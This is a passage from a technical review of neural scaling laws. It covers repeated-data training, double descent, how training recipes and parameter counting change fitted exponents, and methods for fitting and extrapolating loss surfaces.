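| Qin and colleagues | No | Hardly, with the fitted constants | 8 |
| Bryant and Liu | No | Yes | 8 |
| Lovelace and colleagues | Yes | Yes | 6 to 9 |

The choice of formula changes what a developer should train. Lovelace and colleagues used three formulas to predict the best model for a budget of 2 × 10^19 operations and 500 million distinct tokens, then trained all three models. They measured perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss.

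| Formula | Recommended parameters | Passes | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 700 million | 10 | 20.4 |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 950 million | 7 | 19.3 |
| Lovelace and colleagues | 2.2 billion | 3 | 17.7 |

Muennighoff and colleagues had instead advised smaller models and more passes over the data. Lovelace and colleagues traced the disagreement to the basic constants in Muennighoff's 2023 formula, which came from the runs of Hoffmann and colleagues. Those constants explained only 71% of the variation among Muennighoff's own single-pass runs. Constants fitted to the single-pass runs explained 99%, and the two analyses agree when these are used.

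Whether larger models tolerate less repetition depends on whether the training text grows with the model. Chai and Xiong trained eight model sizes on the same billion tokens, and the number of passes that gave the lowest loss fell from about 15 at 127 million parameters to 4 at 2 billion. When the text grew in proportion to the model, the best number of passes barely changed. Qin and colleagues' formula fits these results less well. Its exponents nearly cancel when the corpus is fixed, so R* hardly depends on model size, although the exponents have wide margins of error.

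The loss depends on the order of repeated text as well as on N, D and T. Chai and Xiong found that, with all three held fixed, replaying blocks of text one after another raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte compared with spreading the repeats out.

### How much of the rise comes from poor regularisation

Extra compute should never have to increase the loss, because a developer could always train the smaller model and leave the rest of the budget unused. But *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (Baron, Berman and colleagues, October 2026) showed that, for 100 million distinct tokens, the formula of Lovelace and colleagues predicts that the best loss at each budget falls until around 10^18 to 10^19 operations and then rises.

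They attribute much of this to weight decay, a form of regularisation that shrinks the network's weights slightly at every training step and so makes memorising harder. Lovelace and colleagues had kept it fixed within each of their sweeps, but they had found that increasing it tenfold cut the overfitting constant P by about 70%. The stronger setting was worse for a single pass over the data, but with 250 million tokens and 10^19 operations it lowered the perplexity from 23.1 to 20.3.

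Baron and colleagues tuned weight decay and learning rate for 110 combinations of model size, data and passes over the data. The best weight decay grew by a factor of about 2.5 for a model ten times as large and 4.6 for ten times as many passes. Tuning lowered the minimum loss and moved it to a larger compute budget, but the loss still rose in the largest runs. It kept falling only when they also used ensembling, which averages the predictions of several independently trained networks. On 100 million tokens, the old recipe got no lower than 3.35, while the new one reached 3.27 with 10^19 operations and less than 3.20 with ten times as many.

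Part of the overfitting slope on a measured surface comes from the training recipe. This also applies to the results of Bryant and Liu, who held their settings largely fixed, and of Chai and Xiong, who used one recipe throughout. It is harder to say how much of the slope would remain with perfect tuning.

Baron and colleagues also compared the rival formulas, after extending each to cover ensembles. On both their own runs and another team's, the formula derived from Lovelace and colleagues fitted best and extrapolated best to larger budgets, ahead of those derived from Bryant and Liu and from Qin and colleagues. It is therefore the better-supported choice at present for language models trained on repeated text. The comparison does not cover the region where networks barely beat guessing. Its smallest dataset had 25 million tokens, while Bryant and Liu went down to ten images, and only Bryant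 and Liu's formula has a ceiling on error.

### Double descent

In all the formulas so far, the loss can change direction at most once as the model grows, from falling to rising. In 2019 Preetum Nakkiran and colleagues showed in *Deep Double Descent* that the error of modern networks can fall, rise, and fall again as they grow. Mikhail Belkin and colleagues had coined the name double descent shortly before, but *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) traces the effect to about three decades earlier and notes that it also occurs in linear models.

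Test error peaks where a network can only just fit its training set, as Nakkiran's companion paper *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019) explains. A network of that size has essentially one way to fit every example, including any that contain mistakes, and the resulting function can vary wildly between the examples. A much larger network can fit the same examples in many ways, and training tends to find a simpler one.

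The effect is strongest when some of the labels are wrong. *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024) describes a standard demonstration that trains ResNets on CIFAR-10 for up to 4,000 passes, with 15% of the training labels deliberately falsified. *Class-wise Activation Unravelling the Engima of Deep Double Descent* (2024) found that label noise made the peak higher and moved it toward larger networks. It also found that a peak does not always appear.

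On an error landscape, double descent would form a diagonal ridge, because a larger training set takes a larger network to fit. As model size increases, test error rises to the ridge and then falls. Adding data can also raise test error. A medium-sized network that fits 10,000 images comfortably may only just fit 20,000, in which case the extra images increase its test error. None of the additive, coupled or overfitting formulas above can produce this effect, since in all of them more distinct data always reduces error.

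In the 2024 label-noise experiments, networks well past the peak had lower error than those before it, which counts against the claim that ever larger networks must end at the random-guess level. A measured rise in loss with N could be the approach to a peak, and a formula fitted only to that rise would predict that loss keeps rising indefinitely. But double descent does not prove that the second fall continues indefinitely, and most demonstrations of it use the error rate. Cross-entropy can rise while the error rate falls if a network becomes more confident in its remaining mistakes. The behaviour of extremely large networks on a fixed dataset remains an open question, which the MNIST and CIFAR-100 fits do not settle.

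Early stopping flattens the ridge because it ends training before the network has fitted the mistakes. *On The State of Data In Computer Vision* (2021) reports that double descent is less pronounced with early stopping, and *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) suggests this as one reason it is missing from the large scaling studies of Kaplan, Hoffmann, Zhai and their colleagues. Another likely reason is that language models usually train on their text only once and never come close to fitting all of it. Bryant and Liu also saw no peak, which they attribute to recording the best loss so far and to using grid steps wide enough to miss a narrow ridge.

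### Formulas that can bend

A curve that falls, rises and falls again needs a formula with adjustable bends. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues supplied one in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022). For a single quantity x, such as N or D, and a single bend, it can take the form

y = a + b·x^(−c₀)·(1 + (x^c₁/d)^(1/|f|))^(−f)

When x^c₁ is far below d, the long bracket is close to 1 and the curve above its floor is a power law with slope −c₀. Far above d, the slope changes by c₁, downward if f is positive and upward if f is negative. The size of f sets how gradual the bend is. A large enough upward change makes a falling curve rise. Double descent requires two bends, one where the curve starts to rise and one where it starts to fall again.

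Each bend adds three constants to the three the curve has without bends, so a curve with two bends has nine. In Bryant and Liu's tests this formula did not rank first on any grid, but they gave it a single input combining N and D, which cannot show their separate effects.

The *Unified Neural Scaling Laws* of Caballero and colleagues extend the idea to several inputs at once, including N, D, training steps and even the learning rate. Stripped to its outer layer, the formula is

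y = a₀ + 1/(1/X + 1/a₂)

X is the sum of a learning part, which falls with scale, and an overfitting part. The fraction caps the result just as h/(1 + h) does, with h = X/a₂. The overfitting part also has its own ceiling, so the error of a growing network can level off below that of random guessing, which Bryant and Liu's formula rules out. For cross-entropy, the fraction's cap disappears, so an overfitted network can do worse than random guessing, as expected when it assigns high probability to wrong answers.

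Caballero and colleagues tested the formula on runs outside the fitted range. It gave the best predictions on 14 of 23 image tasks and 8 of 9 language tasks, although three of the five formulas it was compared with were simplified versions of it. On Muennighoff and colleagues' runs with repeated text, its log error was 0.008, compared with 0.062 for the 2023 formula and 0.015 for the best simplified version. Caballero and colleagues did not test Bryant and Liu's formula, and Bryant and Liu did not test theirs.

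This flexibility makes the formula harder to fit and use. With three inputs, every component and no bends, the equations contain 25 constants, compared with 5 in the additive formula. Each fit takes 20,000 optimisation steps from each of 20 random starting points, and the researchers must hold back some runs to choose the number of bends. The constants also no longer have a plain meaning, and finding the best N and D for a budget requires solving a system of equations numerically.

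Adding constants to the formula also cannot reveal a bend that lies far beyond the data. Caballero and colleagues tested this on a toy task in which the error stays flat for hundreds of training steps before it drops. Even with all random variation removed, the formula predicted the far side of a bend accurately only if some of the fitted points were close enough to the bend. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) treats forecasts for such curves as inherently uncertain and replaces the single best fit with a range of plausible continuations.

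## How training choices and parameter counts change the measured surface

The formulas for the error surface use only N, D and sometimes the number of passes as inputs, but every measured point also depends on a training recipe. For a language model, the recipe includes the learning rate, the batch size (how many tokens the model processes between two updates of its parameters) and the schedule, which usually raises the learning rate during a warmup and lowers it towards the end. Changing the recipe, the way parameters are counted or the test text changes the measured surface.

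### Fixed settings, searches and rules

Keeping the training settings fixed across the grid of model and data sizes, as Rosenfeld and colleagues did in 2019, takes the least compute. It also makes the surface easy to reproduce, but settings that suit the middle of the grid may be poor at its edges.

Searching for the best optimisation settings avoids this but takes much more compute. Barkeshli and colleagues define L(N, D) as the lowest loss over all optimisation settings, though in practice this is the lowest over a finite list of settings. Ajroldi and colleagues searched at every point and spent about 79% of their compute on the runs that lowered the learning rate at the end of training. Leaving out these runs would have distorted the surface, because the improvement they gave varied with N, D, learning rate and batch size.

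The third convention is to predict good settings from N and D. Step Law is such a rule, from the team that later produced Farseer. Li and colleagues trained 3,700 models for it, using nearly a million GPU hours, and arrived at

learning rate = 1.79·N^(−0.713)·D^0.307

batch size in tokens = 0.58·D^0.571

where N excludes embeddings. For a billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, this gives a peak learning rate of 0.0016 and a batch of 1.1 million tokens. At that point, which the team had kept out of the fit, the loss was within 0.09% of the best result from 120 runs. Earlier rules missed the best result by 0.4% to 1%. Those errors look small, but the additive formula's average error inside the Farseer grid and SK-Grid was only about 0.8%, so a mediocre rule can cause errors as large as the ones that researchers attribute to the formula.

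The rules also give different learning rates for the same model and data. The one from Ajroldi and colleagues gives 0.0006, while the one fitted by Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* gives 0.0021. Different schedules and batch sizes probably explain part of the gap. When Ajroldi and colleagues chose learning rate and batch size together, the best learning rate rose with D, but when they held the batch size fixed, it fell. Taking the learning rate from one rule and the batch size from another is therefore risky.

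Step Law was fitted to models with 60 million to 1 billion parameters. *Does Step Law Transfer to Small-Scale Language Models?* (Romanyukov, Novikov and colleagues, 2026) tested it on models with 0.25 to 2 million parameters. Step Law's learning rates were too high by a median factor of 4. For a model with 1 million parameters trained on 100 million tokens, it gives a learning rate of 0.027, while the refitted rule gives 0.007. Power laws still described the best settings, but with different constants. The study used one random seed and also changed the text and the tokenizer, so model size may not be the only cause of the difference.

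### What a badly tuned corner does

If the loss above the floor falls from 1.0 to 0.5 as models grow a hundredfold, the slope on log-log axes is 0.15. If poor settings add 0.3 to the smallest model's loss and nothing to the largest model's, the slope becomes 0.21.

Porian and colleagues measured effects of this kind. At low compute, a shorter warmup and better-tuned settings each lowered the loss by up to 0.5, but at the top of their range neither made much difference. Lowering the learning rate at the end of training had the opposite pattern and helped more as compute grew. Poor tuning therefore tends to make a curve too steep, and leaving out the decay tends to make it too shallow. (The 2017 study had already found that retuning could bring stray runs back to the line.)

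Bad training settings can also create a false interaction between N and D. For example, a small model might reach a loss of 3.00 on 10 billion tokens and 2.80 on 100 billion, while a large model reaches 2.60 and 2.40. Both improve by 0.20 with the extra text, as the additive formula requires. But if warmup takes up too much of the large model's shorter run, so that it ends at 2.65, the large model appears to improve by 0.25, which is the pattern that the coupled formulas describe. Bad settings for the small model's shorter run would produce the opposite pattern. An extra loss that depends only on model size, or only on the amount of data, cancels out of this comparison but still changes the exponents.

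Videau and colleagues trained the SK-Grid models with Step Law settings so that poor tuning would not affect the losses. Li and colleagues fitted Step Law to models of up to a billion parameters, trained on 2 billion to 100 billion tokens. SK-Grid includes larger models and both shorter and longer runs, so the settings at its corners, where the additive formula is least accurate, are extrapolated. But poor tuning is unlikely to explain all of the interaction in SK-Grid, because Ajroldi and colleagues found a similar one after searching for the best settings at every point.

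### How fast models should grow with compute

The best-known disagreement over training recipes and parameter counting is between OpenAI's 2020 and DeepMind's 2022 language-model studies. OpenAI found that the best model size grows as C^0.73, where C is training compute, while DeepMind found C^0.50. At the compute budget used for DeepMind's Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, OpenAI's rule gives about 820 billion. The 0.73 includes a correction for batch size; without it, the exponent was 0.88.

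Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that their results differed from OpenAI's because OpenAI had not matched the learning-rate schedule to the length of each run. In June 2024, two teams independently found that other causes mattered more.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, looked at the embeddings, which OpenAI had left out of N. The size of the embedding table grows in proportion to the width of the network. If width and depth grow in proportion, the rest of the network grows as the cube of the width. The total is then

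N_total = N + ω·N^(1/3)

where N is the count without embeddings. Fitting this to DeepMind's models, which had a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, gave ω = 47,491.

| Parameters without embeddings | Embedding parameters | Total | Share in embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2.2 million | 2.3 million | 96% |
| 1 million | 4.7 million | 5.7 million | 83% |
| 10 million | 10 million | 20 million | 51% |
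| 100 million | 22 million | 122 million | 18% |
| 1 billion | 47 million | 1.05 billion | 5% |
| 10 billion | 102 million | 10.1 billion | 1% |

The table covers most of the size range of OpenAI's models. Between its first and fourth rows, the parameter count without embeddings grows a thousandfold, while the total count grows only 53-fold. The choice of count also changes the compute estimate, 6ND.

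To estimate the size of the effect, Pearce and Song assumed that DeepMind's additive formula was correct and used it to generate artificial training curves for 20 models in OpenAI's size range. They then left out the embeddings and fitted a power law to the best results. The exponent was 0.74 with DeepMind's printed constants and 0.78 with the refitted ones.

With the refitted constants, the local exponent of the underlying relation is 0.76 for tiny models, rises to nearly 1 around 2 million non-embedding parameters, and falls to 0.51 for large ones, so the relation is not a power law. OpenAI's straight-line fit averaged over these changes in the exponent, and the error came from extending the line to much larger models.

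Pearce and Song then trained five models, ranging from 0.8 to 4.6 million total parameters. From the same runs, they got an exponent of 0.49 when counting all parameters and 0.74 when leaving out the embeddings. The learning rate had a smaller effect, with a single rate for all five models raising the exponent from 0.49 to 0.58 when all parameters were counted.

The choice of which parameters to count also changes how loss varies with model size at fixed D. If the loss above its plateau falls as N_total^(−0.35), its local log-log slope against the count without embeddings has a magnitude of only about 0.16 at a million parameters. A model-size exponent measured on small networks is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper states which parameters it counts.

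### Last-layer computation, warmup and tuning

Porian and colleagues repeated the 2020 experiment. They trained 16 model sizes, from 5 to 901 million parameters, on two collections of web text, with a batch size and schedule like OpenAI's. They then made one correction at a time, keeping the earlier ones, except that the last step went back to a learning rate without decay.

| Step | Exponent, OpenWebText2 | Exponent, RefinedWeb | Best tokens per parameter, RefinedWeb |
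|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's method | 0.864 | 0.835 | 8 to 1,536 |
| Count the last layer | 0.699 | 0.706 | 9 to 232 |
| Shorten the warmup | 0.603 | 0.602 | 7 to 50 |
| Match the decay to each run | 0.574 | 0.571 | 10 to 39 |
| Tune the optimizer, without decay | 0.518 | 0.497 | 14 to 16 |

The last layer turns the network's internal state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. It is as large as the embedding table but takes far more computation, since the network multiplies by the whole layer at every position while it looks up only one row of the table. OpenAI left the last layer out of its compute estimate. This excludes 93.5% of the parameters the network multiplies by in the smallest model that Porian and colleagues trained, and 8.4% in the largest.

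OpenAI's warmup lasted about 1.6 billion tokens for every model. At small compute budgets, the best run ended before the warmup did, and it used an unusually small model because a smaller model could process more tokens for the same compute. At larger budgets, the warmup was no longer a constraint and most of the additional compute went into larger models. The measured best size therefore started too low and grew too fast as compute increased. Porian and colleagues set the warmup to one token per parameter, which for their smallest model is about 300 times shorter than OpenAI's.

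Hoffmann and colleagues had thought it important to match the learning-rate decay to each run. Doing so lowered the loss substantially, but it moved the exponent by only 0.03 and hardly changed which model size was best.

The remaining correction was to tune the batch size, the learning rate and β₂, which sets how long past gradients affect the AdamW optimizer's updates. At 20 tokens per parameter, a 5-million-parameter model gets only about 200 updates with OpenAI's batch size, compared with about 2,500 with the tuned one. With tuning, the predicted model size at Chinchilla's compute budget came within 15% of Chinchilla's actual size.

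How much each correction contributes could depend on the order in which the corrections are made. To reproduce OpenAI's corrected exponent, Porian and colleagues kept the tuned settings but restored the old counting and warmup, and got 0.717. Correcting counting and warmup together therefore changes the exponent by about 0.22 when done last and 0.23 when done first, so the order made little difference for those two.

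Both teams rank parameter counting as the largest cause. It explains nearly the whole gap between 0.50 and 0.73 in Pearce and Song's analysis, but only 0.13 to 0.17 in the other experiment. One reason is that counting matters more when embeddings make up a larger share of the smallest models, and the simulated models go down to 790 non-embedding parameters, compared with about 330,000 for the smallest trained model.

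Barkeshli and colleagues reproduced the disagreement in January 2026 with two-layer transformers that saw at most 100 tokens of context. With embeddings included, the exponents for model size and data were nearly equal, with a ratio of 0.94. Excluding embeddings changed the exponents to 0.742 and 0.386, though these fits are rough, since the exponents should add up to 1. Changing the parameter count was enough to reproduce the disagreement without changing the schedule. This may be because embeddings make up around half the parameters in even the widest network, given so few layers and a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. The team suspects that schedules and other settings matter more in deeper models.

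They also tried maximal update parameterization, which scales the initial weights and learning rates so that the best learning rate stays about the same as a network gets wider. The average model-size exponent was about 0.5, compared with 0.35 for the standard method, and the best model size grew as C^0.42. The batch size and context length also differed, and they call the result preliminary. If it holds up, training choices affect the exponents even when parameters are counted correctly.

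### How the training text changes the surface

In *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs*, Ardalani, Kang and colleagues (2026) made 23 training sets from one web crawl and trained more than 2,000 models on them. They made 14 of the sets by filtering the pages and nine by having a language model rewrite them. They then fitted the additive formula to the results from each set. Each row below adds a filter to those used in the row above.

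| Training text | α (model) | β (data) | A | B | Floor | Growth of best model size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting web text | 0.26 | 0.23 | 1,012 | 1,537 | 0.35 | C^0.48 |
| Offensive pages removed | 0.44 | 0.18 | 6,415 | 643 | 0.16 | C^0.30 |
| Badly formatted pages removed | 0.39 | 0.17 | 3,212 | 442 | 0.50 | C^0.32 |
| Exact duplicates removed | 0.34 | 0.16 | 2,472 | 157 | 0.05 | C^0.31 |

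Every constant changes with the training set, and α and the floor neither consistently rise nor consistently fall as the text gets cleaner. The curves for different sets often cross, so the best text for a small model may not be the best for a large one. Mixtures of original and rewritten pages did better than either alone, and the best proportion changed with compute. At the compute budget of the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the recommended number of tokens per parameter differed by up to a factor of 182 between sets.

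That last figure deserves little weight, since Llama's budget is about 20,000 times that of the largest model and dataset in the filtering experiments. The fitted constants are also doubtful. For a billion parameters and 10 billion tokens, the constants for the starting text give a loss above 12, which is worse than guessing uniformly among the 128,000 tokens in the vocabulary. Either the fit is poor there or the loss is in an unusual unit. Across the filtered sets, A is correlated with α (rank correlation 0.88) and B with β (0.96). Ardalani and colleagues interpret this as a real trade-off, but a poorly determined fit would produce the same pattern, because a larger coefficient can offset a larger exponent within the measured range.

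The training settings may also have affected the measured exponents. All runs used a learning rate of 0.0003 and batches of a million tokens, so the shortest, with 100 million tokens, had only about 100 updates. Comparisons of exponents between texts are more reliable than the individual values because the settings were the same for every text, though the best settings could differ between texts.

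Other results suggest smaller effects on the exponents. After tuning, Porian and colleagues found that the best model size grew with almost the same exponent on both of their web collections (0.518 and 0.497). Filtering also barely changed the data exponent in the translation experiments. *Scaling Laws Revisited* (2025) treats poor quality as a reduction in the effective amount of data, which predicted the loss well in experiments with deliberately added noise. Text quality clearly changes the error surface, but the evidence that ordinary filtering changes its exponents is weaker.

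Theory doesn't yet predict these changes. Across the filtered sets, the Zipf exponent of token frequencies was almost uncorrelated with the data exponent (−0.005) and only weakly correlated with the model-size exponent (−0.37).

### Floors from different tokenizers and test sets

The loss of a language model is an average per token, so it depends on how the tokenizer divides the text. Suppose a model's total loss on a passage is 600. If the tokenizer splits the passage into 250 tokens, the loss per token is 2.4. If another tokenizer splits it into 200 longer tokens and the model predicts the text equally well, the loss per token is 3.0. Both the loss and its floor are 25% higher with the second tokenizer, although the text is no less predictable.

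The tokenizer also changes the data and model-size axes, because longer tokens mean fewer tokens for the same text, and a larger vocabulary adds embedding parameters. Farseer measures loss in bits per character, so the unit of loss doesn't depend on the tokenizer. In the example, both tokenizers give 0.87 bits per character.

Losses on different test texts are still not comparable. In one of the Step Law experiments, the same settings gave both the lowest training loss, 2.279, and the lowest validation loss, 2.038. A model normally does no better on new text than on its training text, so the validation text was presumably easier. The gap of 0.24 is larger than the entire penalty for limited data that the additive formula predicts for Chinchilla.

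Exponents also depend on the test text. Ardalani and colleagues ranked their training sets by each fitted constant and compared the rankings across test sets. For filtered text, the average rank correlation was 0.32 to 0.46, where 1 means the same order on every test set. For rewritten text, it was 0.54 to 0.91, and the rankings by the floor were the least consistent.

Context length matters too. For two-layer transformers with 100 tokens of context, Barkeshli and colleagues fitted a floor of 2.80, compared with 1.82 for DeepMind's runs. The texts and tokenizers differed, but a network limited to 100 tokens of context also cannot use anything earlier in a document, however many parameters or training tokens it has.

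## Fitting a surface and predicting beyond it

When a set of runs shares a training recipe, a way of counting parameters and a test text, their losses can be summarised in a formula. Most teams fit this formula using the third of the three methods that Hoffmann and colleagues used in 2022. Small mistakes in the fitting have changed the recommended amount of training text by a factor of more than three.

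### A fit step by step

The first step is to choose runs that cover a range of model sizes, data sizes and ratios between the two, because runs at a single ratio can't separate the two penalties. Researchers also decide which runs to leave out. Besiroglu and colleagues recovered 245 runs from a figure in the 2022 paper and dropped the five with the highest losses, which had fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter. Barkeshli and colleagues attribute those losses to poor optimisation. That may be right, but the five runs lie at an edge of the grid where the additive formula tends to fail, so dropping them also removes evidence about that edge.

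The second step is to take logarithms. With e = ln E, a = ln A and b = ln B, the additive formula becomes

ln L = ln(exp(e) + exp(a − α·ln N) + exp(b − β·ln D))

This keeps E, A and B positive and makes a 1% error count the same at a loss of 2 as at a loss of 4.

The third step is to define a penalty for each run's error. If z is the difference between the predicted and measured values of ln L, the Huber loss is

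z²/2 when |z| is at most δ

δ·(|z| − δ/2) when |z| is larger

With the usual δ of 0.001, a run that the formula misses by 10% counts about 10 times as much as one that it misses by 1%. With squared errors it would count 100 times as much, and a few failed runs could pull the whole surface towards them. The formula misses most runs by more than 0.1%, so the fit nearly minimises the average absolute error.

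An optimizer then adjusts the five constants until the total penalty stops falling. It can get stuck in a local minimum, so the standard procedure is to run it from 4,500 starting points, covering every combination of five values each for α, β and e and six each for a and b, and keep the best result.

Researchers test the formula by holding out the largest runs, as Rosenfeld and colleagues did in 2019. Testing larger models and longer runs separately, as Videau and colleagues did, helps because a formula can extrapolate well to one and badly to the other.

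The last step is to estimate the uncertainty in the constants with a bootstrap. Besiroglu and colleagues drew 240 runs at random from their 240, with replacement, refitted the constants, and repeated this 4,000 times. The spread of the refitted constants shows how much they depend on the particular runs, but not whether the formula itself is wrong.

### Why a high R² says little about larger runs

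R² is the share of the variation in loss that a formula explains. Losses differ greatly across a grid, so a formula can explain nearly all of the variation and still make errors that matter. Suppose the losses have a standard deviation of 0.4 and the formula's typical error is 0.036. R² is then 1 − (0.036/0.4)², or 0.992. The same error is 1.4% of a loss of 2.5.

An error of that size corresponds to a large difference in compute. With the constants from the refit by Besiroglu and colleagues, Chinchilla's predicted loss is 1.97, which is 0.16 above the floor. Lowering that loss by 1% would take about 2.1 times the compute, even with the best split between parameters and data.

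Held-out runs inside the grid also have neighbours on most sides, so formulas with quite different shapes give nearly the same predictions there. On SK-Grid, the additive formula had an R² of 0.992 inside the fitted range, but its predictions were off by about 5% for runs beyond both limits.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spend Less, Fit Better*, show the same problem with the choice of constants. They fitted one formula for tuning language models to the cheapest 12% of its training runs, starting from 2,048 different points. The optimizer arrived at many separate sets of constants, and those with the lowest error on the cheap runs did not reliably have the lowest error on the expensive runs.

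### The refit of the 2022 constants

Besiroglu and colleagues, from the research organisation Epoch AI, had no access to the original losses, so they read each run's loss from its colour in the figure, to within about 0.01. They read its model size and compute from its position, then repeated the 2022 procedure.

| Constant | Hoffmann and colleagues, unrounded | Refit | Standard error of the refit |
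|---|---|---|---|
| Floor, E | 1.693 | 1.817 | 0.03 |
| A | 406 | 482 | 125 |
| α (model) | 0.339 | 0.348 | 0.02 |
| B | 411 | 2,085 | 1,293 |
| β (data) | 0.285 | 0.366 | 0.02 |
| Exponent for growth of the best model size | 0.454 | 0.513 | 0.02 |

The first of two problems was rounding. The paper gave the data exponent as 0.28, but a comment in its source file gave 0.2849. At 100 billion tokens, the rounded value raises the data penalty by 13%, from 0.30 to 0.34.

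The other problem was that the optimizer stopped before the fit was finished. Hoffmann and colleagues had averaged the Huber loss over the runs instead of summing it, which made every improvement hundreds of times smaller and so triggered the stopping rule. Correcting the rounding closed most of the gap in fit quality, but even the unrounded constants fitted the recovered runs clearly worse than the new constants did.

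Inside the range of the runs, the 2022 constants and the refit give similar losses. For a billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, the unrounded 2022 constants give 2.36 and the refit gives 2.37. The recommended ratios of tokens to parameters differ much more. At Chinchilla's size, the refit gives about 20 tokens per parameter, while the 2022 constants give around 70.

The early stopping also explains some implausibly narrow margins of error. During the original bootstrap, the optimizer stopped before the constants could move far from their starting values, so every resample gave nearly the same answer. Hoffmann and colleagues therefore reported an interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for the growth exponent of the best model size. Besiroglu and colleagues found an 80% interval about 50 times as wide, and calculated that an interval as narrow as the original would take some 600,000 training runs.

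*Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) reports a second recovery of data from the 2022 paper, with 115 runs. The interval was again more than 40 times as wide as the original. The narrow interval reappeared when each resample started from the finished fit instead of from scratch, a common shortcut that leaves the resampled fits almost unchanged. The 2022 paper's main conclusion, that parameters and data should grow at about the same rate, held in both checks.

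### Fits that agree on the data and disagree beyond it

Even when a fit has fully converged, other constants may fit the data just as well. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) examined four published sets of runs, including the recovered 2022 runs and those for Meta's Llama 3. They applied the standard procedure with 3,125 starting points, then searched for other constants that fitted at least as well. They extended all the fits to 300 times the largest training compute, at 20 tokens per parameter. The resulting estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the set.

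Part of that disagreement came from poor optimisation. The standard fits had a Huber loss between 2% and 180% above the lowest possible value. But better optimisation does not always remove the ambiguity. On an artificial set of runs, two fits within 1% of the lowest possible Huber loss still differed by a factor of 75 in compute. (These factors would look smaller as differences in loss, because the curve is so flat near the floor.)

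Mlodozeniec and Frei propose a search that is guaranteed never to discard the best-fitting constants. It divides the space of possible constants into boxes. They rewrite the formula so that raising any constant can only raise the predicted loss of each run, so two opposite corners of a box give the lowest and highest predictions possible inside it. If even the predictions in this range that are closest to the observed losses would fit worse than the best constants found so far, the search discards the box. Otherwise it splits the box and tests the pieces. A related search gives the range of losses that nearly optimal fits predict for a larger model. This range is more useful to a developer than a single curve, although it still assumes that the additive formula is correct.

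### The bias of fitting parabolas

Instead of fitting the whole surface, many teams use the second method from the 2022 Chinchilla paper. For each compute budget, they fit a parabola to the loss as a function of log N and take its lowest point as the best model size. They then fit a straight line through these points on log-log axes to predict the best size for larger budgets. Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* that this method gives biased estimates even when the losses contain no noise.

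The reason is that the valley is not quite a parabola. Let w = ln(N/N*), where N* is the best size for the budget. With compute fixed, the additive formula becomes

L = E + K·(e^(−αw)/α + e^(βw)/β)

where K depends only on the budget. Close to the lowest point, this is approximately

L = constant + K·(α + β)/2·w² − K·(α² − β²)/6·w³

A parabola can match the w² term but not the w³ term, which vanishes only if α and β are equal. If α is larger than β, the loss rises faster towards small models than towards large ones. This shifts the fitted parabola's minimum towards larger models, so the recommended amount of data is too low.

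Czech and colleagues identify three sources of error: unequal exponents, a wide range of model sizes, and a range centred on the wrong size. The error from unequal exponents grows as the range widens. With the printed Chinchilla exponents, the recommended number of tokens is 0.3% too low if the sizes run from half to twice the best one, and 5.1% too low if they run from a sixteenth to 16 times. When α is three times β, the errors for the same two ranges are 1.7% and 23%. The recommendation shifts by the same factor at every budget, so the growth exponent is correct but every recommended size is wrong.

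A badly centred range causes errors even when α and β are equal. The growth exponent is again correct if the centre is off by the same factor at every budget. If the centre drifts as the budget grows, the exponent is wrong too, and the error increases the further the fit is extrapolated. Here a narrow range is worse, because it may contain few models near the true minimum. In the worst simulated combination, the predicted number of tokens was 35% too high.

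To estimate the practical cost, the team recovered the equal-compute runs published for Llama 3 and extrapolated to the budget of its 405-billion-parameter model, 3.8 × 10^25 operations. The parabola method recommended about 60% more tokens than a direct fit of the surface. If the fitted surface is right, a developer following that recommendation would waste 6.5% of the compute, which Czech and colleagues price at $1.4 million, with a 90% interval of $0.4 million to $2.9 million. (The price assumes chips running at half their maximum speed, but it matches half of the H100's 8-bit speed. At half its 16-bit speed, the cost would be about twice as high.)

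The estimate depends on the surface fit, since nobody knows the true optimum at that budget. Unequal exponents explain little of it, because α and β are nearly equal for Llama 3. In a simulation with nearly equal exponents and a drifting centre, only 0.2% was wasted. The two methods agreed once the team removed budgets whose curves were badly centred or nearly flat, so the layout of the real runs probably caused most of the gap.

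Czech and colleagues recommend fitting the whole surface using variable projection. Once α and β are fixed, the additive formula is linear in E, A and B, so ordinary least squares gives their best values directly. The search then covers two constants instead of five. With 1,024 starting points, it can try 32 values of each exponent, whereas a search over all five constants can try only four values of each. On noise-free data, variable projection recovered all five constants almost exactly. It makes the optimisation reliable, but it can't remove the ambiguity that Mlodozeniec and Frei found, which comes from the runs themselves.

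### L-shaped grids

The largest runs use most of a grid's compute, so Videau and colleagues tested leaving them out. They kept only two low-compute edges of each grid, which together form an L. Along one edge, the smallest models train on increasing amounts of text, which shows how the loss falls with D. Along the other, models of increasing size train on the smallest amounts of text, which shows how the loss falls with N.

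The L-shaped grid used about a tenth of the compute of the full fitting grid on the Farseer runs, and about a fifth on SK-Grid. The table gives the average error, in percent, of formulas fitted only to the L-shaped grid.

| Held-out runs | Farseer runs: additive | Farseer runs: Farseer formula | Farseer runs: Skaling | SK-Grid: additive | SK-Grid: Farseer formula | SK-Grid: Skaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
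| Inside the range | 2.51 | 1.81 | 0.85 | 2.19 | 0.82 | 0.33 |
| Larger models | 4.32 | 2.07 | 0.89 | 6.09 | 1.19 | 0.77 |
| More data | 3.29 | 2.52 | 1.35 | 3.63 | 2.66 | 0.55 |
| Both | 9.82 | 2.37 | 1.51 | 14.63 | 4.64 | 1.15 |

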